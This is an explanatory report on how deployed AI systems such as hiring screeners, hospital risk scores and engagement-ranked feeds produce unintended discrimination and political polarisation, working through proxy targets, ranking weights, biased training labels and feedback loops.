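# Unintended discrimination and political polarisation from deployed AI systems

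## What goes wrong between an operator and an AI system

Organisations use AI systems to sort job applicants, assess borrowers, choose what people see on social media and answer their questions. Some of these systems treat one group worse than another, and some may drive political camps further apart, even where the people running them wanted neither result. Researchers mostly study unintended discrimination and unintended polarisation separately, but in both cases somebody delegates a task to a machine, and some of the harm resulting from how the machine performs it falls on other people.

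*Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022), a chapter on AI governance, uses two invented cases to show what goes wrong between an operator and an AI system. Ted develops a program that screens résumés. He wants it to be free of racial bias, so he leaves race out of its training data. The program still makes biased decisions, because names, addresses and schools correlate with race and the hiring record behind the data was already biased. Mark develops a recommendation model for a social network and gives it the goal of maximising engagement, meaning observable reactions such as clicks, comments, shares and viewing time. The model succeeds, and Mark does not change course when he finds out that it has also sharply increased political polarisation.

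Ted and Mark are both operators. Korinek and Balwit use that word for whoever creates, runs and controls a system, and they acknowledge that these can be different parties. In hiring they often are, since many employers buy their screening software. The operator is therefore best understood as the person or organisation that puts a system to use and sets its task, whoever built it. Ted's case is direct misalignment, in which the system does something its own operator did not want. Mark's is social misalignment, in which the system does what its operator wanted but harms other people. Economists call such harm an externality, an effect on people who did not agree to it and whom nobody compensates.

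A further example keeps the feed, the goal and the rise in polarisation from Mark's story, but this time Mark "is dismayed" by the result. The case is now a direct failure, which Korinek and Balwit attribute to an excessively narrow goal. Classifying a case therefore requires knowing what the operator wanted, not just examining the code or measuring polarisation. Likewise, Ted's screener would be a social failure if the employer learned of the racial gap and did not care, though the harm to the rejected applicants would be the same.

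"What the operator wanted" can mean several things. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes between the instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values that a system might align with. The feed follows Mark's instruction exactly in both versions of his story, but it departs from his values only in the version where he is dismayed.

The distinction matters mainly because it shows who has a reason to act. A dismayed Mark will want to measure and repair the damage, but an indifferent Mark will not, so Korinek and Balwit look to outside pressure to address social failures: informal norms, prohibitions, minimum standards, taxes, and impact assessments modelled on those for airports and pipelines. They also observe that an operator may be unaware of a harm and have little incentive to look for it. Outsiders would find it hard to tell such an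 operator from an indifferent one.

Social misalignment also needs a standard for what society wants, and the theory for this is less developed. No general procedure turns the conflicting preferences of many people into one consistent ranking of every option. Korinek and Balwit settle for a partial ranking, in which people may agree that A is better than both B and C without agreeing on how B compares with C. A system is socially misaligned only if it makes choices that contradict the agreed part. Not every externality counts as misalignment. For example, a company that takes customers from a rival harms the rival, but most societies accept that. Discrimination fits this test fairly well because people broadly agree that minorities should not suffer it, though they still disagree about which gaps between groups are unfair. Polarisation fits less easily because, although many people dislike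 it in general, political camps disagree about what a feed should show instead.

### Three points of failure

To get the result they want, an operator has to work out the goal, convey it to the AI system, and get the system to turn it into the right actions. Korinek and Balwit trace direct misalignment to a failure at one of these steps.

A mistake in working out the goal looks like success while the operator watches only the chosen target. The dismayed Mark would have seen engagement rise week after week. The operator has to learn of the mistake from another source, such as a user survey or a complaint.

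A mistake in conveying the goal tends to show up in individual outputs. In the chapter's example, Tim tells his phone's assistant to "call Jon". The assistant takes the request literally and calls his boss at 11 p.m., but Tim meant his brother, who is in his contacts as "Jonathan". An employer who asks a chatbot to pick out applicants with "good communication skills" runs the same risk if the model favours a polished style of English that the job does not require.

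A failure in turning the goal into action can be the hardest to notice. Ted had the right aim and took what looked like a sensible precaution. Each rejection may look reasonable on its own, and he can see the pattern only by comparing groups. Korinek and Balwit class his case as an implementation failure, because the training data carried a bias that nobody corrected. It could also be classed as a failure to convey what he wanted. Ted gave the program a record of past hiring to imitate, minus one column, and the program imitated it, but he never gave it the goal of avoiding a racial gap. Korinek and Balwit concede that the steps do not separate cleanly, so an operator who finds a fault at one step still has reason to check the others.

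LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that even when a system's goal is well specified, the people in charge may be unable to observe or verify what it is doing. An employer who sees a résumé score of 0.62, for example, cannot tell from the number that the applicant's surname lowered it. LaCroix also separates the parties who build, sell or use a system from the parties it affects, and argues that a system can simultaneously be well aligned for one party and badly aligned for another. The same screening software can save an employer a week of reading and wrongly reject an applicant.

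### How the systems produce their outputs

A scoring model turns a file into a number. Its developer starts from past cases, for instance ten years of job applications, each with its features (degree, experience, postcode) and a recorded outcome (hired or not). In a common and simple form, logistic regression, the model multiplies each feature x by a weight w, adds the products to a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

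p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The operator then chooses a cut-off, say 0.7, and interviews everyone above it. Suppose that past managers hired fewer people from one racial group, and that this group is concentrated in certain postcodes. A negative weight on those postcodes brings the probabilities closer to the recorded outcomes. If the data include race, training can place some of that negative weight on race instead, but once the operator deletes race, more of it falls on the postcodes.

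To order posts for a user, a ranking system gathers the posts that the user could see, which may number in the thousands, and estimates how likely the user is to like, comment on, share or keep watching each one. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the operator has set, adds up the results, and shows the posts with the highest totals first. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a comment has a weight of 5. A post with only a 4% chance of drawing a comment scores 0.20, so it ranks above a post with only a 15% chance of drawing a like, which scores 0.15. The user's reactions then become training data for the next round of estimates. The operator is using engagement as a measurable proxy for what users value. The total contains no term for hostility between political camps, so posts that provoke it rise if they also draw comments.

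A language model, the technology behind chatbots, writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far, selects one, appends it and repeats. Developers shape those probabilities in two stages, first by training the model on enormous amounts of text. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that this text exposes the model to bias and deception as well as useful material. In the second stage, post-training, developers use feedback and reward signals to push the model towards answers that seem more helpful. Most operators leave both stages to the developer and steer the finished model with written instructions. An employer can ask it to rate a résumé from 1 to 10, but the model generates the "7" it returns in the same way as any other text,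 and the employer has no short list of weights to inspect.

### What counts as discrimination and as polarisation

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of risks drawn from earlier classifications, describes unfair discrimination as unequal treatment by AI, often based on race, gender or another sensitive characteristic, that leads to unfair outcomes. Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law forbids discrimination. A hiring screener that deducted points from every woman would be a clear example. Disparate impact means that a rule that is neutral on its face burdens one group more than another without sufficient justification. A screener that rejects anyone with a two-year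 gap in employment treats all applicants alike, but it will turn away more women if more women have taken time out to raise children. The corresponding terms in Europe are direct and indirect discrimination, and how far the law prohibits indirect discrimination depends on the country and the field.

Ted took the obvious precaution against disparate treatment, but his screener could still cause disparate impact. If it passes 60 of every 100 applicants from one group and 40 of every 100 from another, the difference in selection rates is a fact, but calling it disparate impact also requires a judgment that the needs of the job do not justify it. Slattery and colleagues also list a separate harm, unequal performance across groups, where a system works less well for some people. For example, speech recognition might mishear one accent more than others, which can happen without anyone being accepted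 or rejected.

The word "polarisation" needs the same care because it covers several changes that can occur separately. Korinek and Balwit never specify which of these changes Mark's feed caused.

Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, a survey question with answers from 0 (coldest) to 100 (warmest). Someone who gives their own party 80 and the opposing party 20 has a gap of 60. The gap grows to 70 if they lower the opposing party's rating to 10 or raise their own party's to 90, but only the lower rating means more hostility.

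Distance between positions on issues concerns what people think about policy. If the average view on a ten-point scale is 3 on the left and 7 on the right, the distance is 4. If the averages move to 2 and 8, it grows to 6. In a one-sided shift of opinion, both averages move in the same direction. If they move from 3 and 7 to 4 and 8, the distance is still 4, but the public as a whole has moved to the right. An operator who measured only distance would report no effect, while a critic worried about political influence would see a large one. Experiments have found one of these changes without another, so a finding about polarisation means little unless it is clear what the researchers measured.

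### The dispute over the word "misalignment"

Not everyone would call Mark's feed misaligned. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) defines an AI as aligned with an operator H when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do", and many safety researchers have adopted this definition in some form. Christiano presents it as narrower than other definitions. It covers the system's motives but not its knowledge or ability, and it leaves open which goals are right. If Mark doesn't care what happens to his users, he has no alignment problem in this sense, even if the feed harms them.

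Narrow definitions also affect what researchers count. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 sessions between programmers and AI coding tools, records misalignment only when the tool departs from what the programmer asked for or meant and the programmer visibly objects. That rule is sensible for the study's purpose, but if applied to a hiring tool, it would miss every applicant the software wrongly rejected, because applicants give the tool no instructions and never see the conversation.

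*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on harms severe enough to threaten humanity, reserves "misalignment" for systems that knowingly cause harm against their developer's intent. It classes unwitting errors as "mistakes", and harms that changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented as "structural risks". Ted's screener is hard to classify. It looks like a mistake, but the paper interprets "knowingly" so broadly that an "instinctive" bias acquired in training can qualify as misalignment. Mark's feed fits none of the three categories, because it did not act against its developer's intent and Mark could have prevented the harm by changing course. The paper says its categories are not exhaustive.

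Other researchers count the social harm itself as misalignment. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), also from Google DeepMind, treats a technology that falls short of society's prevailing standards of fairness as misaligned in its values. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) call accounts of alignment based on human intentions incomplete. A University of Oxford notice for a talk on the same argument gives the more basic objection that such accounts do not take seriously the need to justify a system to the people it affects. Gabriel and Keeling propose that a system follow principles chosen through a fair process.

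The main objection to the wide usage of "misalignment" is that it can explain too much. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) warns that if every harmful outcome proves misalignment, the word becomes a catch-all for failure and nobody can test a claim of misalignment. A system can cause harm by accident while doing what its operator intends, or depart from those intentions and be harmless. Großmann also criticises appeals to intentions, which people can reconstruct after the event so that almost any bad result becomes "unintended". Mark, for example, could easily express dismay once the damage was public. His dismay would be more convincing if he had written down before the launch which side effects he would not accept.

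Korinek and Balwit's two terms avoid much of the dispute by specifying whose goals are at issue. Some catalogues don't call these harms misalignment. Slattery and colleagues, for example, list discrimination separately from AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones. They also sort risks by intent. Of the 1,612 entries in the version that runs to March 2025, 35% are described in their sources as unintentional and 34% as intentional, while the rest have no clear statement either way.

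Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three meanings of "alignment": reliable task performance, avoidance of social harm, and prevention of a takeover by advanced AI. They note that a feed which maximises clicks while polarising its users can be aligned in the first sense but not the second. They also warn that this ambiguity can misdirect audits. Someone worried about demographic bias could commission an alignment audit and receive a report on whether the model can copy itself.

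## Choosing what the system should predict or maximise

Before anyone collects or cleans any data, an operator has to choose what a scoring system will predict or a ranking system will maximise. What the operator cares about, such as how well an applicant would do the job or whether a user is glad to have read a post, seldom appears in any database, so the operator uses a measurable proxy. That choice can lead to discrimination or polarisation. If the proxy tracks the goal less closely for one group than for another, the system will disadvantage that group even if its data are complete and its predictions accurate. If hostile posts raise the proxy, a feed with accurate predictions will promote them.

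### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who cares about many things but can name only some of them to an AI system. In the model, the world has L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L), and the designer's utility U(s) rises with each of them. Resources are limited by a constraint C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with every attribute, so once the resources run out, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute sᵢ has a minimum value bᵢ. The designer gives the system a proxy utility Ũ that depends on only J < L of the attributes, and the system keeps changing the world to raise Ũ as far as the constraint allows.

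Theorem 1 concerns the attributes that the proxy omits. Suppose Ũ is continuous and rises with every attribute it includes. If the state of the world settles at a point s*, then

s*ₖ = bₖ for every omitted attribute k.

Every attribute the designer left out ends up at its minimum. To prove this, suppose that some omitted attribute k were still above its minimum at s*. The system could lower k by a small amount ε and use the freed resources to raise an included attribute j by a small amount δ. The new state is feasible and has a higher Ũ. Since the system comes to rest only where Ũ is at its maximum, s* cannot be the resting point. The argument does not depend on how the system searches, so a better algorithm would not change the result.

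A floor may be tolerable, so Theorem 1 does not prove that the designer ends up worse off. Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which fully optimising any fixed proxy drives utility down to any chosen level u or below. First, for every u, the set of feasible states worth at least u must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Second, the floor of at least one omitted attribute must be low enough. The compactness condition is also necessary, because without it the system can maximise some incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. When it holds, the usual reason is diminishing returns, which mean that each further unit of an attribute adds less value for the resources it consumes.

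Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content feed. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four values. The sum of their squares can be at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention. Revenue and engagement quality are easier to measure, so the designer includes only those two in the proxy. The table shows one path the feed might take. The starting point and the minimum values of 0 are illustrative.

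| Revenue, quality, diversity, well-being | Proxy total | True total |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

For the first half of the process, raising the proxy also raises the true total, because revenue and quality start low and a unit of attention given to them adds more than the same unit given to diversity. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four are equally worth raising and the true total is at its maximum. After that, raising the proxy lowers the true total. The last step is especially harmful, since the proxy gains about 0.14 while the true total loses almost 1.9.

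The size of the loss depends on the assumptions. Here, no attribute can fall below 0, so the total stops declining at 14.1. Theorem 2 covers cases where an omitted attribute can fall much further. A feed that started at (0, 0, 9, 4.36), with a total of 13.4, would end slightly better off.

One remedy within the model is for the system to hold every omitted attribute constant. The other is for the designer to revise the proxy at regular intervals so that it includes the attributes most worth raising at the time. In the example, the designer would stop using the proxy or change it at (5, 5, 5, 5). Revision is guaranteed to bring improvement only if the system changes the world slowly compared with how often the designer revises the proxy, and does not sacrifice omitted attributes for negligible gains. Both remedies also require someone to observe diversity and well-being, which the designer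 left out because they were hard to measure.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has a single utility function, and they leave the question of how to combine several people's preferences to later work. A total utility of 20 could therefore include a large loss for one group. Discrimination often arises this way, and it can do so without a long period of optimisation.

### Predicting cost in place of need

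American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing, appointments and coordination. Places are scarce, so many hospitals use commercial software to rank patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, comparing its scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, without using race as an input. The hospital automatically flagged everyone at or above the 97th percentile for the programme.

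The score predicted medical costs consistently across the two groups, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. This gap arose because Black patients had medical costs about $1,800 a year lower than white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they had poorer access to care.

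Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped. Suppose two patients each have five conditions, and each condition costs $2,000 to treat. One patient is treated for all five, at a cost of $10,000, and the other for four, at a cost of $8,000. A programme that forecast costs perfectly and admitted patients above $9,000 would accept the first patient and turn away the second, who is just as ill and has had less care.

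Obermeyer and colleagues used two methods to estimate the effect of correcting this. In a simulation, they replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until no such swap remained, which raised the Black share of flagged patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The second comparison is the better guide to what an operator can expect from a new target, because the simulated swaps relied on knowing each patient's actual health.

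The researchers took their findings to the developer, which found the same pattern in its own records of about 3.7 million insured patients. Together they tried a target that combined health with cost. This cut the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at equal scores by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758. In October 2019 New York's health and financial regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software, and asked it to show that the product did not discriminate or stop using it. The company said that the model predicted cost accurately and that hospitals should combine it with other information. In 2024 the US health department extended its anti-discrimination rules to tools that support decisions about patient care.

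The original score was a case of direct misalignment if a hospital used it to find its sickest patients, because it did not serve that purpose. If an insurer used it to find its most expensive patients, the misalignment was social, because the score worked as the insurer intended while disadvantaging patients who were ill but had low medical costs. The replacement, a count of recorded conditions, is a closer proxy for need, but an operator would still have to check it because it misses people whom no doctor has diagnosed.

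### How a feed adds up predicted reactions

The target of a feed is usually a weighted sum of predicted reactions, which Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write for X as

S = Σ wₖpₖ

where pₖ is the predicted probability of reaction k and wₖ is its weight. Estimating the probabilities is a forecasting task. Setting the weights is a judgment by the platform about what each reaction is worth.

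Suppose that a system forecasts likes and comments accurately, and gives a like a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 15. A calm post has a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a comment, so it scores 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25. A divisive post has a 0.05 chance of a like and a 0.03 chance of a comment, so it scores 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.50 and appears first, although half as many people would like it. The calm post would appear first only if the weight of a comment were below 2.5.

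In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", chiefly exchanges among friends and family, over passive viewing. Hagey and Horwitz published the feed's internal weights in the 2021 *Wall Street Journal* article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*. A like counted for 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text for 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare for 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points based on how close the people involved were.

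According to the same documents, Facebook's researchers warned colleagues that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. European political parties told the company that the change had pushed them towards attacks on opponents. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative. In *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, Merrill and Oremus of the *Washington Post* (2021) reported that Facebook's data scientists had linked the angry-face reaction to misinformation and toxicity by 2019. The company lowered the reaction's weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020.

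Facebook answered that partisan division in the United States had been growing for decades before the platform existed. The documents record what kinds of posts did well and how publishers adapted, which is good evidence that the target rewarded hostility. They do not settle the dispute, because they do not compare the feelings of users who had the new ranking with those of similar users who did not. The documents also show that the company had been warned. To the extent that it kept the weights after the warnings, the failure was no longer simply direct and became closer to a social one.

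### The weights on X

In 2023, Twitter (now X) became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted at the time. The formula gave a like a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. For *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the code in the next large release, from 2025, backwards from the finished timeline and found 30 ranking weights, all with a placeholder value of zero. X had kept the working values elsewhere, so outsiders could see which reactions the system predicted but not how much each one counted in the ranking.

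X published working weights on 13 August 2026 (Antipov, 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*). Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reports that the release also included the model's configuration and details of the filters. A like was still worth 0.5 (JOPR, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*), and copying a link to a post was worth 40 times as much. Li and Gao found that a reply's weight had dropped from 13.5 to 5. The table applies each set of weights to the calm and the divisive post, treating every comment as significant. Scores are comparable only within a row.

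| Weights | Likes that one comment is worth | Calm post | Divisive post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 15 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Facebook, 2018 | 30 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| X, 2023 | 27 | 0.185 | 0.43 |
| X, August 2026 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.175 |

X's change narrowed the divisive post's lead but didn't reverse it, because 10 is still well above the tipping point of 2.5. But the table leaves out negative reactions, which can matter more than replies. In August 2026 a predicted click on "not interested" had a weight of −43.2. If the chance of that click is 0.001 for the calm post and 0.003 for the divisive one, their scores become 0.057 and 0.045, and the calm post moves ahead. This protection works only when viewers reject the divisive post, and people who enjoy an attack on the other side have no reason to click "not interested".

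The weights have kept changing. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the code as it stood after 24 November 2026 by the commentator Mick, lists 0.708 for a like, 0.274 for a click, 20 for copying a link, −55.72 for "not interested" and −234 for a report. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts. Measured in likes, the "not interested" penalty has shrunk since August from about 86 to 79, even though its raw value is larger. X has also begun to label posts that fish for replies, and says it does not count predicted replies when it ranks them. Mick could not confirm that this rule is active, because one switch is missing from the public code.

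Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 code also applies multipliers after the weighted sum, so the weights are only part of the target. With the default settings, a reply from an account the viewer does not follow keeps 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, of its score. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else, which added a commercial goal to the estimate of what viewers would react to.

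Li and Gao doubt that adjusting weights can do much. In a weighted sum, enough of one reaction can always make up for a shortfall in another. Under the 2023 weights, a 27-point rise in the predicted probability of a like offsets a one-point fall in that of a reply. They rebuilt X's 2023 ranker, fitted it to 40 million posts about the 2024 US election, and simulated how widely posts linking to low-credibility and mainstream news sites would spread. Of 2,083 sets of weights, 74.3% gave the low-credibility posts more exposure relative to the mainstream ones. The August 2026 weights made no statistically significant difference. A rule that held back a post's score until the system predicted enough replies and quotes did reduce the exposure of low-credibility posts.

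That simulation concerns the credibility of sources, not hostility between political camps. Li and Gao count replies as thoughtful because writing one takes effort, but replies put the divisive post ahead in the example above. Their criticism of weighted sums also applies to polarisation, but their remedy might increase it.

### Why the easiest signals to predict can be the wrong ones

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, gives a psychological reason why engagement is a poor proxy. She distinguishes reactive behaviour, which is fast and emotional, from reflective judgment, which is slower and closer to what people would endorse after thinking it over. Reactive behaviour is easier to predict because it is more frequent and varies less from person to person. A system trained to predict behaviour will therefore learn more about what provokes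 people than about what they value. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study that reached a similar conclusion about X, whose feed treated outrage as a sign of interest.

If Lerman is right, two common responses will fail. Collecting more behavioural data gives the operator more of the same biased signal. Improving the predictions makes the system better at pursuing the wrong target, just as a system with a perfect forecast of cost would still have passed over the second patient. She also argues that publishing the ranking criteria is worth doing but not enough, because users who understand that a feed exploits their anger still get angry.

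The feed then learns from the behaviour it has produced. Lerman cites an earlier experiment, MusicLab, in which participants chose among unknown songs ranked by previous downloads. A few songs became dominant, but these differed between otherwise identical runs, and quality was a poor predictor of which songs they would be. In a political setting, this loop can give more influence to the people who react most. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) models a list of news articles in which a click adds 1 point to an article's popularity and a click followed by active engagement, such as a share, adds 1 + η. With η set to 100, one reader who clicks and shares adds 101 points, while fifty readers who only click add 50 in total. People with extreme views engage more actively, so they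 have more influence over what everyone sees.

Personalisation strengthens the effect. When it is at its maximum in the model, the list for left-leaning users depends only on other left-leaning users, so moderates on the left get a list shaped by the most committed people on their own side. In simulations and in an experiment with human readers, combining personalisation with a high reward for active engagement led people to read more extreme news and moved left and right readers further apart. D'Ignazi and colleagues suggest that Facebook's 2018 change can be understood as an increase in both personalisation and the reward for active engagement. They measured what people read but not how they felt about the other side.

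That gap matters for Lerman's larger claim that amplified hostility generates political polarisation. She argues from other people's studies, and D'Ignazi and colleagues describe the mechanisms as still contested. Her narrower point, that a reaction is weak evidence of what someone values, does not depend on the larger claim.

### A procedure for choosing the target

The operator should first write down the real goal without referring to the available data. "Find the patients who would benefit most from extra care" is a goal, but "find high-risk patients" doesn't specify what they are at risk of. The statement should also name what must not get worse, such as one group's access to the programme or users' warmth towards political opponents, because anything left out may fall towards its lowest possible level.

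The next task is to list several candidate proxies and write down how each could rise while the goal does not.

| Task | Goal | Convenient proxy | How it misleads | Candidate to compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care programme | Need for care | Future cost | People with poor access cost less | Active chronic conditions |
| Hiring | Good work in the job | Managers' past hiring decisions | They repeat the managers' preferences | Performance after hiring |
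| Feed | Posts that users value | Comments | Quarrels produce comments | Survey answers about the post |

The operator should then compare each candidate with the goal, separately for each group. This takes a sample with a more careful measure of the goal, such as one based on a review of medical records. The operator sorts the sample into bands by proxy score and compares the groups on the better measure within each band. If one group is systematically needier than another at the same score, the proxy is unfair to that group, however well it performs overall. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem with cost forecasts this way, and a check on the forecasts' accuracy would have missed it.

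For a feed, the evaluation should also compare left-leaning and right-leaning users. It should test whether both groups value posts with similar scores equally, and whether seeing those posts lowers either group's rating of the other on a feeling thermometer. Lerman recommends repeating surveys within the platform over months, since a single survey cannot show whether exposure is changing what people want. The sample has to include users who rarely comment, because the proxy already gives more weight to those who comment often.

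Political data require extra care. The 2025 version of X's code could label each post as left, right or neutral and count how many of each kind a user received. According to a comment in the code, the label was used only for measurement, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release to contradict that. But they warn that inferring the politics of identifiable people comes close to processing a specially protected category of data under EU law. Surveying volunteers who state their own politics avoids much of this problem.

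Finally, the operator should set dates for revising the target, decide who has the authority to change it, and choose in advance a result that would trigger an early review. A system that adapts faster needs more frequent reviews, since Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee holds only while reviews keep pace with the changes. Frequent adjustment is not enough, however. X changed its "not interested" weight four times between August and the end of 2026, but a new weight brings the feed closer to what users value only if somebody has measured what they value.

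## Checking the training data and the input features

After an operator chooses a target, the system has to learn it from records. Those records can carry group differences into its decisions even if they contain no clerical errors. Managers may have favoured one group in the recorded decisions, the records may include few people from another group, or the same event may be less likely to be recorded in some places than in others.

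### How group differences get into the records

Bias enters a model most directly through the labels, the recorded outcomes that the model learns to predict. If managers rejected capable applicants from one group, those applicants are labelled "not hired", and nothing in the data separates them from applicants who deserved rejection. Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the best-known example. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) recounts journalist Jeffrey Dastin's 2018 report that the tool had learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's".

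Small labelling errors can noticeably change a forecasting model. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, describe an experiment that simulated police officers whose biases affect how seriously they record an offence. The experimenter added or removed between 2% and 20% of the crimes in a dataset and refitted the model each time. Adding 10% was enough to move the model's parameters by more than one standard deviation. Removing crimes had a comparable effect only at higher percentages.

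Sampling bias arises when the data contain too few people from a group, or an unrepresentative selection of them. If 900 of 1,000 training files come from group A and 100 from group B, a model that is wrong about 5% of A and 40% of B has an overall error rate of 8.5%, which may look acceptable. Training tends to produce such models because it reduces the total number of errors, and most of the files belong to A. Collecting more files in the same proportions does little to change this emphasis on A, although it gives the model more examples of B.

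Measurement bias arises when data are recorded less completely or less accurately for some people, as with the medical costs of patients who had poor access to care. Crime reports have the same weakness. Semsar and colleagues summarise a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, who generated artificial crimes and then deleted some of them to match how often victims in each district report crime. Two forecasting models both predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims seldom report. Using victims' reports instead of arrests therefore removes the influence of where officers patrol, but leaves a bias against districts whose residents seldom call the police.

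### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

Ted's screener stayed biased after he deleted race, because other features carried the same information. Such a model can even favour one group more strongly than the managers it learned from did. In a small example, groups A and B each have 500 equally qualified applicants. Most of A live in the southern district and most of B in the northern one. In both districts, managers hired 30% of applicants from A and 15% from B.

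| District | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 30 hired of 100 | 60 hired of 400 | 90 of 500 (18%) |
| South | 120 hired of 400 | 15 hired of 100 | 135 of 500 (27%) |

The operator deletes the group column and trains a model on district alone. The model gives every southern applicant a score of 0.27 and every northern applicant 0.18. If the operator sets the cut-off between the two scores, the model selects all southern applicants, who make up 80% of A and 20% of B. This favours A by 4 to 1, compared with 2 to 1 under the managers. The expected ratio would stay at 4 to 1 if the employer had fewer places and drew southern applicants at random. For 225 places, the number the managers filled, it would expect to take 180 people from A and 45 from B.

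The ratio grows because of the cut-off. The model's scores for the two districts differ by only nine percentage points, less than the gap between the managers' hiring rates for the two groups, but the cut-off selects everyone from one district and no one from the other. Restoring the group column would not help. A model that used it would score everyone in A at 0.30 and everyone in B at 0.15, and the same kind of cut-off would then select only A. The underlying fault is in the labels. If the managers had hired 30% of both groups, both districts would have had a hiring rate of 30%, and district would not have helped the model predict hiring.

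Real résumés contain many clues to an applicant's gender or race. For *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) generated 60,884 artificial résumés that follow US population statistics and had language models score them from 0 to 100. They then separated the influence of gender or race on the score into an effect through education and experience, an effect through name and home state, and a direct effect through none of these. In 80 of their 120 test cases, the résumé had no photograph and did not state the applicant's gender or race. The direct effect was still statistically significant in 49 of those 80 cases.

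Yu and colleagues conclude that the models inferred the attribute from other details and used it. Some of the direct effect may come from individual names, because the researchers merged variables with many values into broad categories before estimating the effects. The 49 cases also include effects in either direction, and the models tested are now old, so the figure cannot be used to predict how often a current screener would discriminate. The finding still means that an employer cannot assume a résumé is neutral just because it has no gender field.

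Deleting every feature that correlates with a protected attribute is seldom practical. Education correlates with race in many countries, but it also matters for many jobs. Yu and colleagues treat education and experience as legitimate and name and address as proxies, but acknowledge that this judgment depends on the law and the setting. For example, an employer hiring for a job with night shifts might have a reason to consider how far away an applicant lives.

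### When a system's decisions become its data

Some systems influence which records they learn from next. An employer finds out how well people perform only if it hires them, and police discover offences mainly where they patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the policing case with one officer, two areas and an urn of coloured balls, one colour per area.

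Each day the officer draws a ball from the urn, returns it, and patrols the area that its colour represents. If the officer discovers a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour. The share of each colour in the urn is the system's current estimate of that area's share of crime. No ball is added for the area that wasn't patrolled, however much crime took place there.

Suppose that a patrol discovers a crime on 10% of visits to area A and 11% of visits to area B. A fair division would send the officer to B about 52% of the time. If x is B's current share of the balls, the chance that the next new ball belongs to B is

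0.11x / (0.11x + 0.10(1 − x))

When x is 0.50, this comes to 0.524, and when x is 0.60, it comes to 0.623. The result is always slightly above x, so B's share tends to keep rising, and Ensign and colleagues prove that it approaches 100%. When the two crime rates are equal, the share settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls, so it doesn't show that the areas are alike.

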